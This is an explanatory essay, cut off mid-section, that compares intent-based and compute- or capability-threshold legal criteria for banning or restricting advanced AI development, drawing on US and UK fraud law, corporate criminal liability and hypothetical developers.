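# Intent-based and threshold-based legal criteria for regulating advanced AI

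## Two ways to say what an AI developer may not do

A law that forbids or restricts some kind of artificial intelligence (AI) development has to define what triggers it, and legislators have two main options. An intent-based criterion, like those in fraud law, depends on what a person or company did and what they aimed at, knew or consciously risked. A threshold-based criterion depends on whether a measured quantity exceeds a set value, regardless of intent. The quantity might be the amount of computation used to train a model, or the model's score on a test of what it can do.

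Some legislators want to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill to do so in the British parliament. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes an American proposal under which a person who attempts to break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Because the penalty could be prison, it matters a good deal what a prosecutor would have to prove.

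Take one prohibition, written twice (both wordings are invented, and so is the figure):

- No one may train an AI model with the intent of creating artificial superintelligence.
- No one may train an AI model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

Under the intent wording, the prosecutor needs evidence of what the company was trying to build, such as board minutes, investor pitches, job adverts and engineers' conversations about the project. The defence will reply that the company only wanted a better coding assistant, and the two sides will probably also argue over what "superintelligence" means. A case under the compute wording is much easier to prove because the company's aims are irrelevant. The prosecutor needs chip logs, cloud bills and a witness who can calculate the total compute from them. However, the court may convict without hearing whether the model was dangerous.

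### The parts of an offence

Criminal lawyers analyse an offence by dividing it into elements. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes published by the American Law Institute in 1962, divides the outward part into conduct (what the person did), attendant circumstances (facts that had to be true at the time) and result (what the conduct caused). The mental element, or *mens rea*, is the state of mind that the offence requires. The Code has no legal force of its own, but *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews twenty-five American states whose provisions on culpability show its influence.

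Suppose a statute made it a crime to train a model without a licence and thereby produce a system that can attack a power grid. Training is the conduct, the missing licence is a circumstance, and the system's new ability is the result. Each element can require a different state of mind. A legislature might require that the developer knew it had no licence, but only that it was reckless about what the training would produce. If the drafters write only "knowingly", the Model Penal Code applies the word to every material element unless a contrary purpose plainly appears, so the prosecutor would have to prove that the developer knew the training would produce that ability. If they specify no state of mind, the prosecutor has to prove at least recklessness, so the ban could also cover a developer who produced the ability unintentionally but consciously disregarded a serious risk of doing so.

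The Code uses four terms for states of mind. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that they were to replace older words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. Strict liability, which needs no proof of any state of mind, sits below all four. Here is how each applies to a result, using the power-grid example:

| Mental element | What the prosecutor has to show | Example |
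|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result was the developer's conscious object | It trained the model in order to get a tool for attacking grids |
| Knowledge | The developer was aware that the result was practically certain | It wanted a coding assistant, but its own forecasts left no real doubt that the ability would come too |
| Recklessness | The developer consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct | Its safety team warned of a serious chance and managers pressed on |
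| Negligence | The developer should have been aware of such a risk, and missing it was a gross deviation from reasonable care | Nobody at the company asked the question, though any careful developer would have |
| Strict liability | Nothing about anyone's mind | The model has the ability, and that is enough |

Proof of a more blameworthy mental state also satisfies a requirement for a less blameworthy one, so a developer that acts on purpose cannot defend itself against a recklessness charge by saying it was never careless.

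Two of the Code's finer provisions could matter a lot for AI. One deals with people who avoid finding out. A person counts as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. A developer who strongly suspects that its finished model has a forbidden ability therefore gains little by not testing for it. But a developer who sincerely believes the model is harmless has a defence to a charge that requires knowledge, even if everyone else in the field disagrees.

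The other provision covers conditional purposes, such as a company's stated plan to build superintelligence only if it can do so safely. Under the Code, a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm the law exists to prevent. The company could argue that its safety condition removes the harm if the legislature wanted to prevent a catastrophe, but not if it wanted to stop anyone from building superintelligence at all. The legislature could settle the question in advance by stating the law's purpose in the statute.

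When a conviction rests on strict liability, the Code by default reduces the offence to a "violation", a category below crime that carries no prison term. A legislature can override that default, but it would then be jailing people who had, for example, honestly miscounted their operations. That miscount would be a defence if the offence required knowledge that the run had crossed the threshold.

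Intent is easily confused with motive and with "intended purpose". Motive is the reason behind an aim. A laboratory that wants superintelligence to cure cancer and one that wants it to get rich have different motives, but both intend to build superintelligence, so the intent wording above covers both. "Intended purpose" is a term from European product-safety law. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* quotes the definition in the European Union's AI Act: "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The term describes a product and does not imply that anyone is guilty of anything. As CEE Legal Matters points out, it fits poorly with general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which have no specific purpose.

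### Rules, standards and proxies

A second distinction is between rules and standards. Legislators settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court settles much of the content of a standard afterwards, when it applies the law to what someone did. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice largely as one of cost: rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for courts judging them later.

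Speed laws use both forms. Section 1180 of New York's traffic law (New York State Senate, *Basic rule and maximum limits*) first sets a standard, forbidding driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent under the conditions". It then sets a rule, a general maximum of fifty-five miles per hour.

The 55 mph limit is an easily measured proxy for safe driving, which is what legislators wanted. It is over-inclusive because it prohibits some safe driving, such as going 60 on a dry, empty highway at dawn. The number alone is also under-inclusive because it allows some dangerous driving, such as going 50 in freezing fog. New York's "reasonable and prudent" clause covers driving too fast in fog, which is a good reason to have both rules. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, which takes the speed-limit example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, accepts that a simple rule is often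 worth these errors because people can follow it and officials can enforce it consistently.

Its examples from technology law are less comforting. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American statute on driverless cars, but defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that the law unintentionally covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal it and write another.

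More detail can reduce such errors. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how finely a law separates kinds of behaviour from whether that detail is set before or after people act. A speed limit that varied with rainfall, tyre wear and vehicle weight would be very complicated, but it would still be a rule because it would be set before anyone drove.

The choice between a rule and a standard is separate from the choice between intent and thresholds. An intent test is usually a standard, since a court has to work out what the defendant was aiming at and whether it fits the statute's words, while a threshold set in computation is usually a rule. But a threshold can also be worded as a standard. "No one may train a model with dangerous capabilities" ignores intent completely, and nobody can be sure what it prohibits until a regulator or judge decides. An intent test can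 likewise be written as a rule. If a statute said that any company whose founding documents name superintelligence as a goal counts as intending to build it, anyone could apply the test by reading the documents.

European regulators have found it difficult to define capabilities in words. The AI Act places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them once its training passes a fixed amount of computation. Deciding which models count as "general-purpose" raised the same problem. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the European Commission considered a precise list of capabilities or tasks unfeasible and chose an indicative criterion based on training computation and the kinds of input and output the model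 handles. In both cases, a number supplements a phrase that developers could not easily apply on its own.

### What the two kinds of AI threshold measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. WilmerHale's briefing describes training compute as operations per second, but that is a measure of computing speed. A compute threshold is a cutoff set at a particular amount of training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, notes that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts and that outsiders can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets.

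A capability threshold is a limit based on what a system can do. Applying one requires a capability evaluation, in which testers set the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and experts judge how far it got. This comes closer to measuring what people fear, but it requires a model to test, so regulators can't apply the threshold until some or all of the training is done. Test results also mean less once developers are aiming for them, and *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes companies now organising their development pipelines around known benchmarks and safety audits.

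Capability and compute thresholds both measure risk indirectly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute a "very imperfect" one, because compute is one step further removed from risk. Frazier and Reddie object in *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* (2025) that small models in sensitive settings can do harm that a compute threshold misses. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators focus on uses and impacts and rely on technical proxies sparingly. But Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is the most suitable measure available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny.

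The two camps are closer than they sound. Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter but warn against using it alone to decide what a developer must do about a risk. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing, whereas under a ban it would lose the model and someone might go to prison. So the usual case for compute thresholds, even if it is entirely right, doesn't justify a prohibition without a further argument.

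### Acting before harm, and proving it

Some laws apply only after someone is injured. In an ordinary negligence suit, the injured person sues, and a court asks whether the defendant should have foreseen the injury. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* anticipates that AI developers will say the particular path to the harm was too novel or obscure for anyone to predict, and argues that this defense misplaces responsibility.

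*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a ban on "whatever could lead to extinction" could not be enforced until it was too late, when a lawsuit would be useless. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.) The essay instead favors strict liability for clearly defined precursors, such as a demonstrated ability to replicate without human help, much as nuclear agreements count kilograms of plutonium.

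The argument is strong against offences that require a catastrophic result. It is weaker against a ban on systems that *could* cause one, since a court can in principle find a risk before anything happens, though proving it would be hard. It does not apply to intent-based offences, because a developer who trains a model with a forbidden aim has committed the offence on the first day of training, long before any harm. The essay also argues that companies facing only fines will go as close as they can to the limit of a vague definition. That is a reason to avoid a loosely worded intent test, but the essay predicts the same behaviour under a compute cap.

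The standard of proof also depends on the kind of case. A criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil claims need only be more likely true than not. The difference may hardly matter for a compute threshold, because a complete set of chip logs can meet either standard. It could matter a great deal when proving intent, since a few emails describing ambitious goals might be enough to support a fine but not nearly enough for a conviction.

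### Four test developers

Four hypothetical developers illustrate the differences. Developer A announces that it is building superintelligence but uses little compute. Developer B uses vast compute to train a weather-forecasting model. Developer C sets out to make a useful assistant and finds that the assistant has dangerous abilities. Developer D splits its training into pieces so that each stays under the legal threshold. The table shows roughly which developers each criterion covers.

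| Developer | Intent to build superintelligence | Compute threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Caught | Missed | Missed, unless it succeeds |
| B | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| C | Missed | Depends on the size of the run | Caught, once someone tests |
| D | Depends on its aim | Missed, if the law counts each piece separately | Caught, if the model is able enough |

A simple compute threshold would ban B's weather forecasting, which almost nobody wants to ban. A is harder to judge. If small training runs can't produce anything dangerous, a law that catches A punishes only a boast. But if better methods keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, A may be exactly the developer the law should cover, and a compute threshold will miss it by a wider margin each year.

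C has no forbidden purpose when it starts training. Once its own tests reveal the dangerous abilities, it knows about them. If it then carries on, a statute that requires knowledge or recklessness could apply to it from that point, though one that requires purpose still would not.

D's manoeuvre has many precedents. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". Shortly afterwards, as *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts, it became clear that the Soviet Union planned to use a loophole by sending missiles along an orbital path and bringing them down before they completed a circuit. D's manoeuvre complies with a bare compute threshold. Under an intent-based law, it shows that D knew where the line was but leaves open what D was trying to build, which is what matters under such a law. The AI Act blocks the crudest version of the manoeuvre by counting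 "cumulative" computation, but Erben and colleagues found that the word needs further clarification, because developers now merge models, train one on the output of another and update old ones so often that it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

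## How fraud law works without a closed definition

Fraud is the natural model for an intent-based AI law. Since 1872, American prosecutors have relied on the phrase "any scheme or artifice to defraud", with no list of schemes attached. They have used it against swindles that nobody in 1872 could have described, and judges are still deciding what it covers.

### What the prosecutor has to prove

The phrase "scheme or artifice to defraud" comes from the mail fraud statute, section 1341 of Title 18. Congress later repeated it in section 1343, *Fraud by wire, radio, or television* (U.S. Code, 2023), which covers telephone calls, emails and other electronic messages. Courts interpret the shared words the same way in both statutes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Scheme and Artifice to Defraud*, an archived manual for federal prosecutors. Wire fraud normally carries a maximum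 of 20 years in prison.

The prosecutor must prove a scheme, meaning a plan to get someone's money or property by deceiving them. The statutes mention schemes to defraud "or" to obtain money or property by false pretences. The Supreme Court explained in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that judges read these two phrases together rather than as separate offences, so every scheme has to be aimed at money or property.

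The defendant must also intend to deceive. A salesman who honestly repeats a false claim about a car is not guilty, however careless he was. The defendant must also have been trying to get the money. In 2020 the Court threw out the convictions of two officials who had closed lanes to the George Washington Bridge to punish a local mayor and invented a traffic study as cover. The scheme cost the bridge's owner some wages, but the officials weren't trying to get that money.

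The lie must also be material. Neither statute uses the word, but the Court read the requirement into both because fraud had always required materiality at common law, the body of law that judges built up case by case. Under the traditional test, a lie is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do, or if the defendant knew or should have known that this particular listener would. For example, if a painter pretended to support a client's football team to get work, the lie would hardly be material.

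The last element, use of the mails or wires, gives the federal government jurisdiction and has little to do with guilt. Wayne Schmuck, a Wisconsin car distributor, turned back the odometers on used cars and sold them to dealers. The mailings in his case were the title forms that the unsuspecting dealers later sent to the state, and in 1989 the Supreme Court held that those were enough.

### State of mind in Rule 10b-5 and the Fraud Act

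American securities law has a similarly open ban. Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 1942, forbids any "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" and any untrue statement of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. The clause on untrue statements doesn't mention a state of mind, so it could be read to cover careless errors.

In Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder (1976), the Supreme Court held that an investor suing under Rule 10b-5 has to prove "scienter", an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and that negligence is not enough. The president of a small Chicago brokerage had persuaded customers to put money into escrow accounts that did not exist, and had spent it. To keep the secret, he allowed nobody else to open his mail. The customers sued the firm's auditors, Ernst & Ernst, for negligently failing to notice the rule about the mail and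 ask what it was for, but did not accuse them of taking part in the fraud. The Court left open whether recklessness would be enough, and the federal appeals courts have since accepted that it can be.

That choice determined who was liable. If an AI statute had the same requirement, a cloud company that carelessly failed to notice what a customer was training would escape liability, as the auditors did.

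Under the United Kingdom's Fraud Act 2006, which applies mainly outside Scotland, a person commits fraud by false representation if they dishonestly make a false or misleading statement, know that it is or might be false or misleading, and intend to gain by it or to expose someone else to loss. The Act does not define "dishonestly". The leading explanation comes from a civil case, Ivey v Genting Casinos (2017).

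In 2012 the poker professional Phil Ivey won about £7.7 million at a London casino. He and a companion had pretended to be superstitious and persuaded the croupier to turn the valuable cards around, so that he could recognise them from tiny irregularities in the pattern on their backs. The casino refused to pay and Ivey sued. The UK Supreme Court ruled against him, although he sincerely believed he had played within the rules, and it restated the test for dishonesty. A jury first works out what the defendant knew or believed about the facts, then judges the conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people. The defendant need not have realised that ordinary people would disapprove. In 2020 the Court of Appeal confirmed that the test applies in criminal trials.

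| Law | State of mind | Is a deceived victim necessary? | Is a financial loss necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail and wire fraud | Intent to deceive in order to get money or property | No | No |
| Rule 10b-5, in a suit by an investor | Intent to deceive, or in most courts recklessness | Generally yes | Yes |
| Fraud Act 2006, false representation | Dishonesty, knowledge that the statement is or might be misleading, and intent to gain or to cause loss or a risk of it | No | No |

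### One case, from the bid to the verdict

In Kousisis, Pennsylvania's transport department wanted to restore two Philadelphia landmarks, the Girard Point Bridge and the 30th Street Station. The federal government paid for much of the work on the condition that contractors give a share of the business to firms owned by socially and economically disadvantaged people. Stamatios Kousisis, a project manager at Alpha Painting and Construction, promised that Alpha would buy about $6.4 million of paint supplies from one such firm, Markias.

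Markias never supplied any paint. Kousisis negotiated directly with his real suppliers and had them send their bills to Markias, which added a few percent and forwarded the invoices to him. He wrote two cheques, one to Markias for its markup and one for the cost of the supplies. He reported to the state that Alpha was making qualifying payments to Markias. Alpha did the painting well and made a gross profit of more than $20 million, while Markias earned about $170,000.

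To convict, the jury had to be sure that Kousisis meant to deceive the state. Juries rarely have a confession, so they infer intent from what people did and wrote. The documents in this case included false reports of payments and a commitment letter setting out the pass-through arrangement. Markias added nothing to the paint except a fee, so routing the invoices through it made sense only as a disguise. The person running the arrangement worked for the company that gained most from it. Some of this could have an innocent explanation on its own, since many middlemen charge a markup for handling paperwork, but the combination is hard to explain unless the aim was to fool the state. The jury found Alpha and Kousisis guilty on three counts of wire fraud and one of conspiracy, and the judge sentenced Kousisis to nearly six years.

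English judges reasoned in much the same way in Twyne's Case in 1601. While one creditor was suing him, a farmer named Pierce secretly signed over everything he owned to another creditor. But he kept the goods, and went on shearing the sheep and marking them as his own. The court listed the "signs and marks of fraud" in the transaction. One was a clause in the deed stating that the gift was honest and made in good faith, which the judges thought was unusual for an honest deed.

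### An offence that is complete before anyone loses money

Kousisis argued on appeal that he couldn't have defrauded the state, because it had paid for good paintwork and received it. The Supreme Court disagreed, because wire fraud requires a scheme to "obtain" money or property, and a person can obtain something while giving fair value in return. The justices drew on an 1840 Maine case in which a man traded away a horse by falsely claiming it was a well-known animal called "the Charley". The court upheld his conviction even though the horse was perhaps worth as much as what he got for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) describes the injury as the spending itself, which the victims did because they believed lies.

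The scheme doesn't have to succeed either. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in Kousisis but not with all of the reasoning, noted that the wire fraud statute prohibits the scheme rather than the completed fraud, and compared it to the law of attempt. The government doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the lie. Someone who sends ten thousand emails from a fake bank has committed wire fraud even if a spam filter stops every one, provided that a message crossed a state line. In England, the Fraud Act doesn't require anyone to be deceived either, though the main offences it replaced did.

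Open-ended law can therefore apply early enough, but the police may still find out too late. Alpha's deception came to light only after the state had paid. The Chicago brokerage's customers learned the truth when its president killed himself and left a note. In both cases the law would have permitted an arrest years earlier, but nobody outside knew there was anything to investigate. A developer training a prohibited model on its own computers would be at least as hard to spot. An intent-based offence allows early action, but the authorities need inspections, reporting duties or informants to learn of the offence in time.

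### How courts stretched the words and cut them back

For decades federal judges read the fraud statutes more and more broadly. By the 1980s they had upheld charges of defrauding people of an honest election, of their privacy, and above all of the "honest services" of officials and employees. The Supreme Court ended this expansion in 1987 with *McNally v. United States*. A party chairman in Kentucky had used his influence over the state's insurance business to make an insurance agency share its commissions with other agencies he named. Between 1975 and 1979 the agency passed on $851,000, part of it to a company that he and an associate controlled. The scheme was plainly corrupt, but prosecutors had not shown that it made the state pay more for insurance. The Court held that the mail fraud statute protects only property. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Corruption and the Limits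 of Federal Fraud Statutes* recounts that the justices feared a broader reading would leave the statute's "outer boundaries ambiguous", and told Congress to speak more clearly if it wanted one.

Congress replied the next year with section 1346, a single sentence that extends "scheme or artifice to defraud" to schemes that deprive someone of "the intangible right of honest services". It does not define honest services, and lower courts spent 22 years trying to work out what the term meant.

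In 2010 the Supreme Court considered the appeals of Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, and two other defendants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deprivation of Honest Services*, each proposed a different limit on the law. One wanted prosecutors to have to prove a breach of state law, another foreseeable harm, and Skilling private gain. The Court adopted none of these. It found that most of the cases before McNally involved bribes or kickbacks, and it confined section 1346 to bribes and kickbacks because it thought a wider reading would raise vagueness problems. Three justices thought the section was too vague to save. Skilling had taken neither a bribe nor a kickback, so his conduct fell outside the section. But the majority did not define "bribery" or "kickbacks", and Bloomberg Law called its guidance on where to find their meaning "cryptic".

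Prosecutors had meanwhile found another way around McNally. In 1991 the federal appeals court in New York accepted that people have a property right to control their own assets, and that a defendant violates it by withholding information they would want before spending money. Prosecutors used this "right to control" theory to convict Louis Ciminelli, a Buffalo builder who had helped tailor the bidding requirements for state-funded development work to his own company, which then won a $750 million project. He was sentenced to 28 months in prison. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the theory because it would make almost any deception a federal crime. By then the government had conceded that the theory was wrong, after relying on it for decades.

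Two years later, in May 2025, the government won *Kousisis v. United States*. According to the question the Supreme Court had agreed in 2024 to decide, the federal appeals courts were split six to five on whether a lie that costs the victim nothing overall can be fraud. Until the ruling, a contractor could go to prison in Philadelphia for a lie that was not a federal fraud in New York. The Court held that such a lie can be fraud, as the appeals court in Philadelphia had, but left the meaning of "material" unsettled. The government had suggested that a lie should count only if it goes to the essence of the bargain, a stricter test than the traditional one. Justice Thomas doubted that a promise about who supplies the paint for a bridge repair contract would meet that test. Justice Gorsuch worried that, on the majority's reasoning, a babysitter who hides an old burglary conviction but does excellent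 work might face 20 years in prison.

These cases show that leaving definitions to the courts can cause long delays and uncertainty. The right-to-control theory lasted 32 years. Ciminelli's scheme dated from 2013, and the Supreme Court ruled on his case in 2023. Kousisis waited almost six years for the Court's ruling after the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. More than 150 years after Congress passed the mail fraud statute, lawyers still can't be certain what makes a lie material. Congress could have settled several of these disputes sooner by amending the law, but apart from section 1346 it mostly left them to the courts.

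The delay, though, came mainly from disputes over what the scheme had to be aimed at, not over the mental element. Courts had to decide what counts as property, which services have to be honest, and whether the victim must end up poorer. Nobody seriously argued that juries could not tell whether Kousisis meant to deceive the state. In a ban on training a model "with the intent of creating artificial superintelligence", the phrase that judges would most likely spend thirty years interpreting is "artificial superintelligence", and leaving out intent would not avoid that problem.

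Throughout these years, lying about an investment in order to steal the money was clearly fraud, whether in 1873, 1990 or 2025. The uncertainty affected people whose conduct was borderline, and it was serious for them because several went to trial on theories that the Supreme Court later rejected.

### Would the method work for AI?

The best reason to copy fraud law is that closed definitions invite evasion. Before 2006, England relied on a set of specific deception offences. In 1996 the House of Lords quashed the convictions of several men who had lied to obtain mortgages, because the offence required them to obtain "property belonging to another". When a lender transfers money electronically, its own bank balance shrinks and a new balance appears in the borrower's account, and that new balance never belonged to the lender. Parliament added an offence for money transfers within months, and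 ten years later it replaced the main deception offences with a general fraud offence in the Fraud Act. The Act also covers false statements submitted to a machine, because people had doubted under the old law that a machine could be deceived.

AI methods change at least as quickly as payment systems, so a list of forbidden techniques would probably go out of date in the same way. Developer D, with its split training runs, is already doing what the mortgage borrowers' lawyers did. According to a commenter on *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, the American ban on "assault weapons" listed models and features, but the features were largely cosmetic, and more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. This is one person's reading, not a study of the ban's effects, but it illustrates how a detailed definition can drift from its purpose.

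*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* takes the opposite view, arguing that society can tolerate fuzzy definitions in ordinary crime because it can absorb the mistakes. If a court confuses manslaughter with murder, the result is tragic but limited, whereas an AGI ban that companies mostly avoid could end in catastrophe. The essay cites as a warning multinationals that arrange their affairs right up to the legal edge of tax evasion. Tax law is a strange example because it has more precise lines than almost any other field, which is why companies find the edge so reliably.

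The point about mistakes is harder to answer. Fraud law improved by trial and error over decades, and this was acceptable because no single acquittal did irreparable damage. If one prohibited training run could cause a catastrophe, a court can't learn from that case and do better in the next. Thresholds have the same problem, since one set too high would permit the catastrophic run just as a lenient judge would, and with less debate about whether to allow it.

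Some people think the definitional problem is exaggerated. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, the LessWrong writer TsviBT, who claims no legal expertise, observes that the law already deals with states of mind that nobody can see. For example, a killing is murder only if the killer meant it and did not reasonably believe that their own life was in danger. TsviBT also argues that a ban could work despite loopholes, because most researchers want to publish their work and feel that society approves of it. That seems right for academics and for staff who could easily find other jobs, but it is less convincing for a company that has raised billions of dollars to build AGI.

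The comparison with murder and fraud fails because the act of training a model may not reveal the developer's intent. In a fraud case, a prosecutor can compare what Kousisis told the state with what he paid for, and the difference is itself evidence that he meant to deceive. Training a model involves no lie, and the chips, the data and most of the code may look the same whether the company wants a coding assistant or a superintelligence. The jury therefore needs other evidence of the company's aim.

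The usual signs of fraud are also weaker here. Secrecy proves little, because AI companies have lawful reasons to hide their methods from competitors. Asking who gains doesn't help much either, because a useful assistant and a superintelligence would both make money. TsviBT recognises a version of this difficulty, noting that a ban would have to cover a general-purpose "scientist" AI and that a company building one could plausibly claim it was only making a tool. Prosecutors would have one advantage because, unlike fraudsters, companies looking for investors and engineers have reason to advertise their ambitions, as Developer A does. But company lawyers would soon stop the advertising once a ban was in force.

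The test in Ivey works because ordinary people have been lying, and catching each other lying, all their lives. Jurors have no comparable sense of when an engineering project becomes an attempt at superintelligence, so they would have to rely on expert witnesses, who disagree about this.

Judges would also be short of precedents. When section 1346 proved too vague, the Supreme Court could save it by relying on decades of bribery and kickback cases that everyone agreed it covered. A new AI offence would have no such core of decided cases, so the legislature would have to establish clear cases itself, perhaps by writing examples of forbidden projects into the statute.

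Fraud also usually leaves a victim who wants their money back and goes to the police. This difference from an AI ban is smaller than it seems, because Pennsylvania was satisfied with its paintwork until it learned of the deception, and in bribery both sides have reason to keep quiet. Prosecutors in those cases depend on auditors and insiders, as enforcers of an AI ban would from the start.

A law could bring back some of fraud's advantages by requiring every company planning a large training run to declare in writing the run's purpose, the computation involved and the results of its safety tests. If a company lied, investigators could compare its declaration with its internal messages and chip logs, much as prosecutors compared Kousisis's promises with his invoices. American drafters would have to choose the offence carefully, because the Court in Kousisis repeated its earlier view that tricking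 the government into granting a licence is not property fraud, since a licence is not property in the government's hands. A developer that lied to get permission to train would therefore probably not be guilty of wire fraud for that lie alone. It could still be guilty under section 1001, the general ban on false statements to the federal government, which applies even if the liar was not seeking money.

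## Proving what a company, or an AI system, intended

Kousisis ran the paint scheme himself, so the jury had to work out one man's intentions. A training run at a large laboratory involves many people. One team forecasts the model's capabilities, another buys the chips, and the executives who approve the run may not have read any of the forecasts. A court needs a rule about whose state of mind counts before it can decide what the company intended.

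### Whose mind counts as the company's

American federal courts hold a company guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule is called *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). The Supreme Court approved it for criminal cases in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of a railway whose managers had paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments. The rule applies even if the employee is junior and disobeying orders. In 1972 an appeals court upheld an antitrust conviction of Hilton Hotels because a purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, had threatened to stop buying from a supplier, although his managers had told him not to. If an AI ban followed this rule, one research lead who steered a training run towards superintelligence could make the company guilty, whatever its board wanted.

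The rule helps less when no single employee knows enough to be guilty. In 1983 and 1984 a customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury to add up what the employees knew, so that if one knew one part of the reporting requirement and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The federal appeals court in Boston approved this instruction in 1987, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into compartments and that the company's knowledge is the sum of those compartments.

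This "collective knowledge" doctrine is disputed. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to apply it in a civil case about false claims for government money, because pieces of knowledge held by innocent employees did not show that the company knew its claims were false. Courts have also been reluctant to combine employees' intentions in the way the Boston court combined their knowledge. If one engineer knows what a training run will produce, and another, working elsewhere in the company, hopes to build superintelligence, nobody has trained the model with that aim.

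English law long went to the other extreme. Under the identification doctrine, a company has a guilty mind only if someone who counts as its "directing mind and will" has one. In 1971 the House of Lords cleared Tesco of advertising washing powder at a price it was not charging, because the fault lay with a store manager, who was too junior to qualify. In 2018 the High Court refused to revive a prosecution of Barclays over its fundraising from Qatar during the financial crisis, because the board had kept the final say over the deals, so even the chief executive and finance director did not qualify. The doctrine therefore made large companies harder to convict than small ones.

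Parliament has since loosened the rule for attributing crimes to companies. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty of an economic crime if a "senior manager" commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the business, which would probably cover a laboratory's head of research but not an on-call engineer. The Act's list of economic crimes includes fraud and bribery but nothing about training AI. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained a clause extending the senior-manager rule to all offences. A new AI statute could also set its own rule.

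The 2023 Act also created an offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since 1 September 2025. A large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or subsidiary commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation, unless the organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud or could not reasonably have been expected to have any. The prosecutor must still prove that somebody committed fraud, but the court then examines the company's precautions and does not need to consider what its directors knew.

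All these rules concern the company, which can only pay a fine. To send an executive to prison for an intent-based offence, the prosecutor would normally have to prove that executive's own state of mind.

### What a laboratory's papers would show

A prosecutor who has to prove that a company trained a model in order to create superintelligence would naturally start with the company's public goals. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024, announced that it had one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. American courts generally let prosecutors use a company's own statements against it. But a mission statement describes what a company hopes to do over many years, and the offence concerns a particular training run, so the company could say that this run had a more modest aim.

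Research plans are better evidence because they can connect the training run to the aim. A memo saying that the model will design its successors until no human researcher can keep up would be hard to explain as a plan for a coding assistant. Compute budgets show whether the company took the plan seriously. If the "superintelligence" group received 80 per cent of the company's chips, the executives probably meant the name literally, but if it received one per cent, the name may have been marketing. A budget cannot show what the chips were for, as Developer B's enormous weather model demonstrates.

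Internal test results mostly prove knowledge, since they establish when somebody learned what the model could do. They are weaker evidence of aims. A company that checks every week whether its model can improve its own code may be hoping for that ability or guarding against it, and it would run the same test either way. A jury would learn more from what the company did after a positive result.

Companies will also change what they write once a statute punishes them for their aims. A federal judge found in 2024 that Google, having learned from the antitrust case against Microsoft, had trained its employees not to create "bad" evidence, such as messages about market share. He still ruled against Google, relying largely on its actual market share and its contracts, which it could not easily avoid putting in writing. If employees avoided writing about a company's aims, a prosecutor enforcing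 a ban on those aims would have less other evidence to rely on.

Some of this adaptation would be harmless, such as renaming the superintelligence team. The danger is that companies stop making forecasts. If the offence requires only recklessness, a safety researcher's warning becomes strong evidence for the prosecution, and a cautious lawyer will advise against asking for one. An offence that requires purpose creates less of this pressure, because a company's written concern about a result is some evidence that the company did not want it. Legislators who choose a recklessness standard should therefore probably make forecasts and tests compulsory, and let a company that acted on them use them in its defence.

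### Abilities that nobody chose but somebody foresaw

Suppose a statute makes it a crime to create or release a model that can attack a power grid. Developer C wanted to build a useful assistant, but its model turns out to have that ability. If the offence requires purpose, C is innocent. Under the other tests, C's guilt depends on who at the company foresaw what, and how confidently.

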